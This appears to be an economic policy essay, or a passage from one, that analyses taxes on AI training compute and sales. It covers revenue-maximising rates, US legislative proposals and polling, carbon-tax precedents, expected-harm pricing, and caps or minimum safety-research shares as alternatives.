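A tax on AI sales makes a new model less profitable, even if the compute used to train it is untaxed. In the earlier example, the $20 billion run brings in $50 billion of extra sales, of which 40% is left after paying to serve the customers. A 3% tax on those sales would take $1.5 billion from the developer, as much as a 150% tax on the final run, without adding to the run's cost.

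Wyden's tax has a similar effect, because inference also happens in data centres. If the $30 billion spent on serving those customers all goes on compute, the tax adds about $930 million to it and another $31 million to the final run, for a total of $960 million. On the same assumptions, Virginia's tax takes about $240 million and the Salinas tax about $220 million. All four together would take $2.9 billion, which would reduce the developer's gain from a run from $19 billion to about $16 billion.

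These taxes also make the final run slightly smaller. A 3% revenue tax takes 7.5% of a 40% margin, so each extra dollar of compute earns 7.5% less than before. With the logarithmic value curve, the developer makes the run 7.5% smaller, as it would under a compute tax of:

1 ÷ (1 − 0.03 ÷ 0.4) − 1 = 8.1%

A 3% tax on data-centre receipts has exactly the same effect, which combines higher training costs with higher inference costs. At fivefold growth, either tax would delay runs of a given size by about 18 days.

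Higher tax rates on sales would have a larger effect. Osmonbekov reports that Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, said his company would be willing to pay a 10% token tax. A 10% tax on sales, if borne by developers, would shrink the run as much as a 33% compute tax.

### Can a 3% tax take all of the profit?

Michel (2026), of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues in *Senator Wyden’s AI Tax Could Push Data Center Tax Rates Above 100* that even a 3% tax on receipts could end data-centre construction in the US. Michel starts from a Tax Foundation model of a $1 billion data centre with $220 million of revenue and a 15% profit margin, or $33 million before tax. Existing federal, state and local taxes take between 24% of that profit in Charlotte, North Carolina, and 80% in Santa Clara County, California. A 3% receipts tax would add $6.6 million, or 20%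 of the profit.

The arithmetic is correct, but total taxes in Santa Clara come to exactly 100%. To get above that, Michel lowers the margin to 10%. The new tax is then 30% of a $22 million profit, and total taxes exceed 100% in four of the 12 places.

At that margin, though, the Santa Clara data centre's tax rate would probably be above 100% even without Wyden's tax. Its existing taxes were $26.4 million in the first case, mostly property and electricity taxes, which don't fall with profit. If the combined federal and state income tax rate is about 28%, the $11 million drop in profit lowers the bill by only about $3 million. The data centre would owe roughly $23 million on a profit of $22 million.

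Michel also counts the full $6.6 million as extra tax. If operators can deduct it from taxable profits, they save $1.4 million in federal income tax. With that deduction and the original 15% margin, Santa Clara's total is about 96%.

The bigger problem is that Michel assumes that operators' prices stay fixed. If the tax made data centres unprofitable, companies would build fewer of them until prices had risen by 3.1%, which would cover the tax. Foreign competitors might hold prices down, and then more data centres would be built abroad. In either case, a tax that takes all of an American operator's profit would not raise the price a developer pays to rent training compute by much more than 3%.

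#### Profit on old models and profit on the next one

A receipts tax takes a share of profit equal to the tax rate divided by the profit margin. Lautz and colleagues give the example of a 4% tax, which can take from 40% to 200% of a company's net income. Those figures correspond to margins of 10% and 2%.

Some developers make no profit. Casar's 3% tax would have added about $1 billion to Anthropic's operating loss in the first nine months of 2026. But Anthropic would owe the tax on sales of its existing models whether or not it trained another. That part of the tax could take a full year's profit without changing the company's gain from its next training run. Only the tax on the extra sales from the new model would reduce that gain.

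Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a more extreme case, which Osmonbekov describes as a one-time 50% tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI that would give Americans shares in the companies. At Anthropic's May valuation of $965 billion, half of the company was worth about $480 billion, far more than any compute tax considered so far would collect. Yet a training run that would raise the company's value by $19 billion without the tax would still raise it by $19 billion afterwards. The original owners would get half of that increase, so they would still gain from the run.

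Such taxes can still leave a company short of cash for its next run, and investors might put less into AI companies if they expected the government to take shares again.

### Why economists prefer not to tax compute

The standard argument against taxing compute comes from the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees, who showed that, under certain conditions, a government should tax what people consume and not the inputs to production. Suppose a drug company can test a set of molecules with $100 of compute or $150 of laboratory work. A 100% compute tax raises the cost of using compute to $200, so the company chooses laboratory work. The tests now use $50 more of society's resources, and the government collects nothing. A tax on the finished medicine could have raised money without making the company switch to the more expensive method.

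Albrecht applies this to AI. Other companies use compute for drug discovery, weather forecasting and fraud detection, so a compute tax raises the price of all of those. Chips and data centres are also capital, and Chamley and Judd, in another well-known result, argue against taxing capital in the long run. If investors respond to the tax by building less, workers have fewer machines to work with and earn lower wages. In Albrecht's view, AI makes this harm to workers harder to avoid, because AI capital can easily replace them or move elsewhere.

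Albrecht points out that the waste from a tax grows roughly with the square of the rate, so doubling a small tax about quadruples the waste. This favours a low rate on many things over a high rate on one.

Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood developed the most detailed framework for such choices in *The Future of Tax Policy*, a Brookings paper from January 2026. They are partly concerned that AI could shrink the government's income. Ramzanali cites their figure that about three-quarters of federal tax revenue comes from labour. Albrecht describes the framework as separating taxes on the stock of compute, such as chips and data centres, from taxes on the flow of AI services. Korinek and Lockwood compare taxing compute to taxing steel during the industrial revolution, and are more sympathetic to taxing the services. They would exempt sales to other businesses, to avoid taxing inputs.

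Albrecht objects that a tax on AI services with that exemption is an ordinary sales tax or value-added tax, and shouldn't be called a compute tax. This seems right. Developers buy compute as businesses, so the tax that Korinek and Lockwood prefer would add 0% to the price of training compute. It would affect training only by lowering what developers earn from consumers.

#### Where the argument stops

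This leaves open whether a government should tax training to make it safer. Diamond and Mirrlees's result assumes that production doesn't harm outsiders, so it doesn't rule out a corrective tax on training. Albrecht accepts that a compute tax would slow automation and calls the tax sensible for someone who simply wants less AI.

The result also assumes that the government can tax pure profits in some other way. Ramzanali points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they aren't profitable, despite their enormous valuations. Lautz and colleagues expect existing taxes on corporate profits and capital gains to raise this revenue eventually. They may well be right about the revenue, but these taxes, like others on profit, would do little to discourage training.

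### The rate that raises the most money

A government that cared only about revenue would choose a much higher compute tax than 3%. Let C be what developers would spend on compute without a tax, and ε the price elasticity. At rate t, the tax collects:

t × C ÷ (1 + t)^ε

A higher rate collects more from each dollar of compute, but developers buy less. Revenue stops rising when a small increase in the rate loses as much as it gains, which happens when:

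1 + t = ε × t

Solving for t gives the revenue-maximising rate:

t = 1 ÷ (ε − 1)

A revenue-maximizing rate exists only if the elasticity is above 1. It is 200% at an elasticity of 1.5, the top of the range for developers' responses, and about 670% at 1.15. If the elasticity is 1 or lower, a higher rate always brings in more revenue. At exactly 1, revenue approaches C without reaching it.

The table shows what a broad tax would collect from the illustrative developer, which planned to spend $10 billion on R&D compute.

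| Tax rate | Elasticity of 0.5 | Elasticity of 1 | Elasticity of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | $0.3 billion | $0.3 billion | $0.3 billion |
| 100% | $7.1 billion | $5 billion | $3.5 billion |
| 200% | $11.5 billion | $6.7 billion | $3.8 billion |
| 400% | $17.9 billion | $8 billion | $3.6 billion |
| 1,000% | $30.2 billion | $9.1 billion | $2.7 billion |

#### Runs that stop altogether

The formula assumes that developers always respond by buying somewhat less. But a developer that cancels its programme pays no tax, so revenue can drop suddenly. Take the three hypothetical developers with $10 billion programmes and break-even rates of 40%, 200% and 500%. Suppose they can't make the programmes smaller, and that one developer's exit doesn't change the others' break-even rates.

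A tax just under 40% collects $12 billion from the three developers. Just above 40%, the weakest developer stops training and revenue falls to $8 billion. Revenue then rises to $40 billion at 200%, falls to $20 billion when the second developer stops, and reaches $50 billion at just under 500%. Above that, no one trains and the tax collects nothing.

The tax that raises the most revenue therefore stops two of the three programmes and leaves the third running. A tax can stop some frontier runs and still raise money, as long as it doesn't stop them all. But setting the tax that high would be a large gamble, because nobody outside the last company knows its break-even rate. If public services depended on the money, a finance ministry would have good reason to stay far below any rate that might stop the last programme.

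#### Why the actual rates are so low

Relocation lowers the revenue-maximising rate for any government that acts alone. If moving abroad raises the elasticity of compute in the taxing country to 3, that rate is 50%. For a single state such as Virginia, the elasticity is probably far higher. At an elasticity of 20, the rate is only about 5%.

The rates in the federal proposals are low for other reasons too. The Democratic staff's white paper says its changes "will not end data center development". Its tax also covers storage, cloud services and inference, so a low rate can raise a lot of money. A tax on frontier training has a much narrower base. At the spending rates estimated earlier, OpenAI and Anthropic together use roughly $26–31 billion of R&D compute a year. A 100% tax with an elasticity of 1 would raise $13–16 billion from them, or about $40 for each person in the US. Albrecht quotes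 Korinek telling the Wall Street Journal that a compute tax would raise "a little bit of money".

### The rates side by side

To raise the price of R&D compute as much as a 200% broad tax would, an electricity tax would have to be $2.86 per kWh, or a tax on data-centre receipts 67%. If the illustrative developer's $30 billion programme depends on $75 billion of sales, a 27% revenue tax would take the same $20 billion as the broad tax.

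A tax that collects more money can have a smaller effect. A 124% tax on the final run would delay runs of a given size by six months but collect about $550 million, because the developer would shrink the run. Casar's tax would collect nearly three times as much but delay runs by about 18 days.

The table's bills for the four existing or proposed taxes include what the developer would owe on the new model's sales or inference. All bills are illustrative. They use the middle case unless the table gives a range, which runs from the low case to the high case.

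| Tax or decision | Added to the price of training compute | Tax bill |
|---|---|---|
| Casar, 3% of revenue | none | $1.5 billion |
| Salinas, 1 cent per kWh | 0.7% | $0.2 billion |
| Virginia, 1.1 cents per kWh | 0.8% | $0.2 billion |
| Wyden, if the rate is 3% | 3.1% | $1 billion |
| Making the final run small enough for a six-month delay | 124% | $0.6 billion |
| Waiting a year, narrow base | 1,400% | $14 billion |
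| Waiting a year, broad base | 125–200% | $12.5–20 billion |
| Break-even, narrow base | 1,900% (400–5,900%) | $19 billion ($4–59 billion) |
| Break-even, broad base | 200% (20–900%) | $20 billion ($2–90 billion) |

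## What rate could be enacted, and what to do if it is too low

The US Congress is unlikely to tax training compute by more than a few per cent before 2029, and may well not tax it at all. The rate would have to be well over 100% to delay or stop the illustrative developer's R&D programme. A government that can pass only a small tax can still make it more effective, for instance by charging high rates on only the largest amounts of compute. It can also limit compute directly.

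### Polls on taxing AI

Many Americans support taxing AI companies, but how many depends on how pollsters ask. Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026) reports a June survey of 1,000 US adults, which the polling company sponsored itself. Respondents saw a list of seven policies and ticked all those they would want state or federal policymakers to adopt. Taxing AI companies and data centres to pay every American a dividend came first, with 39.9%. Removing tax breaks for data centres got 35.9%, and 8.7% ticked "Do nothing".

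Support is much higher when people don't have to pick from a list. The campaign group Working Families Power and the Justice Research Fund contacted 2,511 working-class registered voters for a poll, according to The New Republic. Common Dreams reports that 69% supported taxing large companies that replace workers with AI and putting the money into an unemployment fund. This was the least popular idea in the poll.

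Support also depends on what the money is for. Data for Progress, a progressive polling organisation, found that 74% of voters supported a tax on AI companies to fund a job-creation programme, but only 59% supported one to fund a universal basic income. A Just Capital survey, *65% of Americans Believe They Should Financially Benefit From AI Wealth*, found that the most popular way to share AI wealth was a cash payment funded by a tax on AI profits.

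CSAIP's *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026) describes a survey in which people read short arguments for and against each of 79 AI policies before choosing a side. Of these policies, 61 still had more supporters than opponents, but policies on taxation did significantly worse than those on jobs and training.

None of these results shows that people would support a tax of several hundred per cent. Someone who favours "a tax on AI companies" could easily have 3% in mind. Large numbers don't always put people off. Stanciuc (2026), in *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*, reports 69% support for making AI companies hand half their stock to a public fund. But most of these polls offer people something in return for the tax, such as a dividend or a job, and a tax that stopped training would raise less money to fund those benefits.

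### Congress after the midterms

Republicans in the Senate disagree about taxing AI. Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) quotes Mike Rounds of South Dakota, who co-chairs the Senate's AI caucus: "If you start to tax it, you slow it down, and it goes elsewhere". Rounds would rather see decisions about AI made in America than in China. His worry seems exaggerated at the rates in current bills, because a 3% revenue tax would delay the illustrative developer's runs by only about 18 days. The objection is much stronger against a rate high enough to slow training.

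Josh Hawley of Missouri, a Republican critic of AI companies, told Roll Call that the push to tax them was "not bad". He wants to give working people a say in how companies use AI and whether data centres come to their towns, and to protect them from higher electricity prices. A few Republicans might therefore vote for a modest tax on data centres, but a heavy tax on training would need much stronger support.

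Greg Casar, whose bill would tax AI sales, is more willing to slow AI down so that workers have time to adjust. In an interview reposted as MATR's *The bill to tax A.I. tokens* (2026), he was asked whether the US had to keep up with China and replied that becoming more authoritarian, accepting major security risks or having mass unemployment "does not sound like leading the world". That is a reason not to race at any cost, but it doesn't settle what the US should do if a tax allowed Chinese developers to take the lead.

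The companies have been vague about AI taxes. Dario Amodei wrote in a January essay, quoted by Roll Call, that extreme inequality would justify "a more robust tax policy". But neither OpenAI nor Anthropic responded when Fortune (2026) asked whether they supported the proposed AI taxes. Even a low rate attracts fierce opposition. Critics call Ron Wyden's tax on data-centre receipts a national internet tax, as Schmad (2026) reports in *Top Senate Dem's new tax idea gets torched*.

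#### The industry's election spending

The AI industry also spent on the November elections, mainly through super PACs, which are American political groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) puts their spending at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. The money came from two opposing networks. Leading the Future, whose donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

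Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law, in a Democratic primary for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. In South Carolina, groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate. She lost to an opponent who had called her "Data Center Darline".

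White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, finds that most of the money the crypto and AI industries spent on competitive races backed losers. That doesn't prove AI money is powerless. According to Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending by late October had gone to contested general-election races. The illustrative developer would also owe $20 billion under a 200% broad tax, about 250 times what all the AI super PACs spent, so companies facing such a bill would have good reason to spend far more on fighting it.

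#### What the new Congress can pass

Democrats won both the House and the Senate in the 2026 midterms, but Donald Trump has two years left as president (Franzen, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, 2026). Wyden is likely to chair the Senate Finance Committee (OPB, *Democrats will try to roll back Medicaid cuts, stop tariffs*, 2026) and could give an AI tax a hearing and perhaps a vote. Senate rules let some tax bills pass with a simple majority, but Trump could veto the bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers.

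An AI tax may not be a high priority for Democrats on the Senate Finance Committee. In *Sen. Wyden outlines Democratic Finance Committee agenda for upcoming Congress*, Elmer (2026) summarises their plans as making life more affordable and increasing oversight of corporations.

Voters are unhappy about data centres. Stan reports that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, and Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger over them with helping Democrats win. States don't need the president's approval, so more of them may copy Virginia's electricity tax. But a state that charged much more than Virginia does would mostly drive data centres to neighbouring states.

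### How far carbon prices got

Carbon taxes are a useful precedent, because governments introduced them to make people do less of something profitable, and economists had estimated the harm. In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency put the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide at about $190. In 2021 the International Monetary Fund estimated that the average price on the world's emissions was $3 a tonne, less than 2% of that damage.

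Burning a barrel of oil releases about 0.43 tonnes of carbon dioxide. With oil at $70 a barrel, carbon prices convert into these percentage taxes:

| Carbon price | Per tonne | As a tax on oil |
|---|---|---|
| World average, 2021 | $3 | 2% |
| British Columbia, 2012 | about $30 | 18% |
| Sweden, 2021 | about $137 | 84% |
| Estimated damage | $190 | 117% |

The world average is close to the rates in the American AI bills. Sweden's rate is much higher, but it took 30 years to rise from 250 kronor a tonne in 1991 to about 1,200 kronor in 2021, an average increase of about 5% a year. For much of that time Sweden charged industry a far lower rate than households, partly because factories could move abroad. Frontier developers could make the same argument for a discount.

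British Columbia set its carbon tax at 10 Canadian dollars per tonne in 2008, raised it to 30 by 2012 and then froze it for six years. The rate reached 80 dollars in 2024, and the province abolished the tax for consumers the next year. Australia repealed its carbon price after two years. By comparison, a tax that halves the exponential growth rate of training compute would have to rise about eightfold between its first and third years.

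Some governments do tax cigarettes at several hundred per cent. The World Health Organization recommends that taxes make up at least 75% of the retail price, which is 300% of the price before tax, and about 40 countries meet that standard. They usually took decades to get there, and they had overwhelming evidence that smoking is harmful. A developer could also perhaps avoid a compute tax by moving a training run to China, whereas making cigarettes there wouldn't spare smokers the tax at home.

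### The rate that expected harm would justify

Suppose the illustrative developer's $1 billion run has a one in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe that costs $1,000 trillion, about eight years of the world's economic output. The expected harm is $10 billion, so a tax equal to that amount would be 1,000% of the run's cost. The rate changes in proportion to the probability of catastrophe.

| Chance of catastrophe | Expected harm | Tax on a $1 billion run |
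|---|---|---|
| One in a million | $1 billion | 100% |
| One in 100,000 | $10 billion | 1,000% |
| One in 10,000 | $100 billion | 10,000% |
| One in 100 | $10 trillion | 1,000,000% |

The choice between these rows is guesswork, but it matters because the developer's narrow break-even rate is 1,900%. A 10,000% tax would stop the run as planned, while a 1,000% tax would let it go ahead, though probably at a much smaller size. Counting only the developer's profit and the expected harm, the run is worth doing if the chance of catastrophe is below about one in 53,000.

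Some people concerned about AI think the risk is far higher than in any of the first three rows. AI Futures Project gives an example rule that would limit each of three companies to an average risk of about 1% a month while AI takes over AI research. Even at that level, the tax on one month's risk would be $10 trillion. No developer could pay that, so the tax would amount to a ban.

#### Should the first developer pay more?

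A flat rate works badly if the first company to train a new generation of model adds more risk than those that follow. Suppose four developers each plan a $1 billion run. The first run would cause $10 billion of expected harm, and the other three would cause $1 billion each. The average is $3.25 billion, so a flat tax would have to be 325% to raise as much as the total expected harm.

The tax can lead both the leader and a follower to the wrong decision. Suppose the leader's run is worth $8 billion and the follower's is worth $4 billion, so their break-even rates are 700% and 300%. The leader goes ahead even though its run does more harm than it earns, and the follower stops even though its run would earn more than the harm it would do.

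A law could instead impose a surcharge on any run larger than all previous runs. Each developer would then prefer to let someone else go first, which might slow the frontier by itself. But followers also add risk, because each additional company with a powerful model is another place it could be stolen from, and one of them may have worse security or publish the weights. The surcharge should therefore be smaller if the main worry is misuse rather than the unknown behaviour of a new kind of model.

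### Getting more from a low tax

The size of a developer's programme depends mostly on the tax on its last dollar of compute, so a government can charge a high rate on that dollar and still keep the total tax bill low.

#### Thresholds and rising rates

The simplest way is to exempt compute up to a threshold. A threshold of $1 billion a year, for example, would spare small developers such as MiniMax and Z.ai at their 2025 spending. An exemption can also leave the tax's effect on large developers' compute unchanged. With the logarithmic value curve, the illustrative developer's last dollar of R&D compute is worth $1 at its planned $10 billion and $2 at $5 billion. A 100% tax on compute above $5 billion would double the price of further compute, so the developer would stop at exactly $5 billion. It would pay no tax, but its programme would shrink as much as under a 100% tax on all its compute.

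The government could also use several bands. Suppose it exempts the first $2 billion, then charges 50% up to $4 billion, 100% up to $6 billion and 300% above that. The table compares these rules for the illustrative developer, assuming an elasticity of 1. The last column shows what happens if R&D compute turns out to be twice as valuable as the government expected.

| Rule | Compute bought | Tax bill | Loss to the developer | Compute bought if it is twice as valuable |
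|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | $10 billion | none | none | $20 billion |
| 100% on all compute | $5 billion | $5 billion | $6.9 billion | $10 billion |
| Rising bands | $5 billion | $2 billion | $3.9 billion | $6 billion |
| 100% above $5 billion | $5 billion | none | $1.9 billion | $10 billion |
| Cap of $5 billion | $5 billion | none | $1.9 billion | $5 billion |

Every rule except "no tax" halves the programme, but the flat tax costs the developer more than three times as much as the threshold or the cap, so a developer would presumably fight it harder. The rising bands cost more than the threshold but are much less likely to fail if compute becomes more valuable, as it probably will when AI improves.

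These rules are worse at stopping a programme altogether. If the developer can't shrink its $10 billion programme, a $5 billion exemption raises the broad break-even rate from 200% to 400%, because the tax falls on only half the compute. A threshold also gives a company a reason to split into several smaller ones, so the law would have to add up the compute of related companies, as felipecalerof notes.

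A threshold set in FLOP covers more developers every year as compute gets cheaper. If the price falls by a third a year, compute that costs $1 billion today will cost about $300 million in three years. A threshold set in dollars avoids this, but lets every developer buy more untaxed FLOP each year.

#### Rates that rise automatically

A legislature can vote once for a tax that rises whenever compute exceeds a target. Switzerland did something similar with its levy on heating fuels, which started at 12 francs a tonne of carbon dioxide in 2008 and increased when emissions missed their targets. It reached 120 francs, the legal maximum, in 2022. Voters had rejected a law in 2021 that would have raised the maximum to 210 francs, so the rate still had a political limit.

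The US has a precedent for an adjustable rate in the Universal Service Fund, which subsidises telephone and internet services. Telecoms companies pay it a percentage of certain revenues, and the regulator resets the percentage every quarter. The rate rose from under 6% in early 2000 to over 36% in 2025 without Congress voting on each increase. An op-ed from the Office of Rep. Greg Casar cites the fund as a model for an AI tax that would be adjusted to stop AI from raising unemployment.

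For a compute tax, the rule could be:

new (1 + t) = old (1 + t) × actual compute ÷ target compute

Suppose the target is $5 billion and the rate starts at 100%. If the elasticity turns out to be 0.5 rather than 1, the illustrative developer buys $7.1 billion of compute. The rate then rises to 183%. After two more adjustments, the rate is 267% and the developer buys $5.2 billion. The government gets close to its target without estimating the elasticity.

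This works less well in an industry that grows so fast. If untaxed compute would grow fivefold a year and the target grows 2.24-fold, a yearly adjustment always corrects the previous year's excess. With an elasticity of 1, actual compute would stay at more than twice the target. Quarterly adjustments would reduce the excess to about 22%. If the target is for the whole industry, one developer's extra compute raises every developer's rate, so each has less reason to limit its own compute.

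### Choosing between a tax and a cap

A tax fixes the price of compute but leaves the quantity uncertain, while a cap does the opposite. Martin Weitzman showed in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) that when a government doesn't know exactly how much an activity is worth to companies, the better choice depends on how quickly the harm from another unit rises as companies do more, compared with how quickly its value to them falls.

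Let v be the fall in the value of the next dollar of compute for each extra $1 billion bought, and h the rise in the harm it does. Let σ² be the variance of the government's error about the value. If both change in straight lines, and the government sets the tax and the cap as well as it can, the expected advantage of the tax is:

σ² × (v − h) ÷ (2 × v²)

With σ at $1 and v at $2, the tax is better by about $190 million if h is 50 cents, and the cap is better by $500 million if h is $6. The tax lets developers buy more compute when it is worth more, which makes sense if harm rises slowly, because an error in the quantity then does little damage. The same error does much more damage if harm rises steeply.

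The case for a cap is clearest when there is a sharp danger threshold. Suppose runs become dangerous at $600 million of compute and the illustrative developer plans a $1 billion run. If its elasticity is 0.5, a tax of 178% is needed to reduce the run to $600 million. If its elasticity is 1.5, the same tax reduces the run to $216 million and needlessly sacrifices much of its value. A $600 million cap would hold the run to $600 million in both cases.

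felipecalerof uses this reasoning to recommend caps for catastrophic misuse and loss of control, where harm may jump suddenly, and taxes for job losses and other harms that grow more smoothly. But this assumes that the government knows roughly where the jump is. If it could be anywhere between $1 billion and $10 billion with equal probability, each extra dollar of compute within that range adds the same expected harm. In Weitzman's formula, h is then zero, which favours a tax. The argument for a cap gets stronger as tests of models narrow down where the danger starts.

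In 1996, Robert Stavins extended Weitzman's analysis with another reason to prefer a cap. Uncertainty about harm doesn't by itself favour either a tax or a cap, but it favours a cap when harm and value rise together. A breakthrough that makes models much more capable would probably make compute both more profitable and more dangerous, and under a tax, developers would respond by buying more compute. In the example where the tax was better by $190 million, the cap becomes better by about $60 million if each extra dollar of value brings 50 cents of extra harm.

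For catastrophic risk, this probably favours a cap, or a tax that rises so steeply that it acts like one. Weitzman's rule also compares a tax and a cap that are each set at their best level. If politics keeps the tax at 3%, even a badly chosen cap might do more.

#### Are limits easier to pass?

Politicians who worry about catastrophic risk have already proposed limits. Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban superintelligent AI permanently and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator has set safety rules (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reports about as much support for their bill as other polls find for AI taxes.

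*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, wouldn't need a tax rate, but it would need a workable definition of superintelligence. Its definition includes any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, and a court might decide that the best current models already do this. A limit on compute would be easier to interpret but, like a tax, would need the president's signature.

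### A cap with a tax below it

felipecalerof's design has three parts. Each company would have a yearly cap on its R&D compute. Below the cap it would pay a tax that starts at a threshold and gets steeper as the company approaches the limit. A separate cap would apply to individual training runs, so that a company couldn't put its whole allowance into one enormous run. Companies could earn a higher R&D cap by getting approval for a safety case, meaning a detailed argument that they can manage the risks of moving faster.

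Combining the tax with a cap on training compute is attractive when a legislature won't pass a high rate. The tax gives developers a reason to slow down before they reach the cap, and the cap still limits them if the tax is too low. For example, a 3% tax would hardly affect a developer just below the cap, but the developer still couldn't exceed it.

Like any broad compute tax, this design depends heavily on distinguishing R&D compute from inference compute. felipecalerof suggests checking a company's reported R&D compute by subtracting its inference compute from all the compute it owns, but a dishonest company could overstate its inference compute. The cap on single runs would still catch very large training jobs.

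The cap also holds back only the companies that reach it. Those behind can keep growing until several have equally capable models, which felipecalerof admits is worse for some risks. Developers can learn from published research and from each other, so a cap on each company may slow the whole field less than expected. The government might also set the cap so low that it seriously damages the industry, or so high that it has no effect for years.

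Trading permits wouldn't solve the problem of who gets to use the compute. Under a carbon cap, companies can trade permits because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it comes from. felipecalerof points out that this isn't true of compute, since a FLOP at a frontier developer may be much more dangerous than one at a start-up. The buyers willing to pay the most for permits might be the ones taking the biggest risks.

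### Minimum shares for customers and safety

AI Futures Project proposes controlling how companies divide their compute instead of how much they have. A company might have to use at least 70% to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research whose code and results it publishes. That would leave at most 5% for making models more capable.

For a company like Anthropic in 2025, this would be extremely strict. Epoch AI's estimates put R&D at about 60% of its compute spending. Cutting that to 5% is a twelvefold reduction, which would take a tax of about 1,100% if the elasticity were 1. AI Futures Project assumes that the safety research would also improve capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would. With that included, the reduction is sixfold and the equivalent tax is about 500%.

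The developer would pay no tax and, if it found enough customers, could earn money from the compute it moved to serving them. It would still lose most of its capabilities research, so it would probably oppose the rule as strongly as it would oppose a very high tax.

Auditors can't reliably separate safety research from capabilities research. Publishing the safety research is meant to address this, because a company has little reason to do capabilities research if competitors can read the results. But the company may also avoid using its best models and methods in safety experiments for fear of giving them away, which could make the research less useful. AI Futures Project would start with a minimum of about 5% and raise it only if the work produced more safety than capabilities.

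Companies could cheat on the customer share by having an outside firm use their models to generate training data and send it back. AI Futures Project would therefore ban them from buying AI-generated data or training on customers' data. Auditors with access to the companies' internal systems would have to check compliance with both bans, though whistleblowers might be enough if the penalties were severe.

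A fixed share also becomes less strict as a company grows. If its total compute quadruples every year, 5% of the total will equal 60% of the starting total in less than two years. A cap on the amount of compute doesn't loosen this way unless the government raises it. But regulators could set AI Futures Project's shares without forecasting how much compute is dangerous, and could tighten them when tests show that models are improving too fast.

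Either design could start small. AI Futures Project recommends trying a safety minimum of 5–20% now, mainly to build the auditing that a stricter rule would need. felipecalerof sees a case for passing a weak restriction early and tightening it later, since a legislature may accept a weak one more readily. The same essay also gives the opposing argument that a government with the power to slow AI may use it when another policy would work better.
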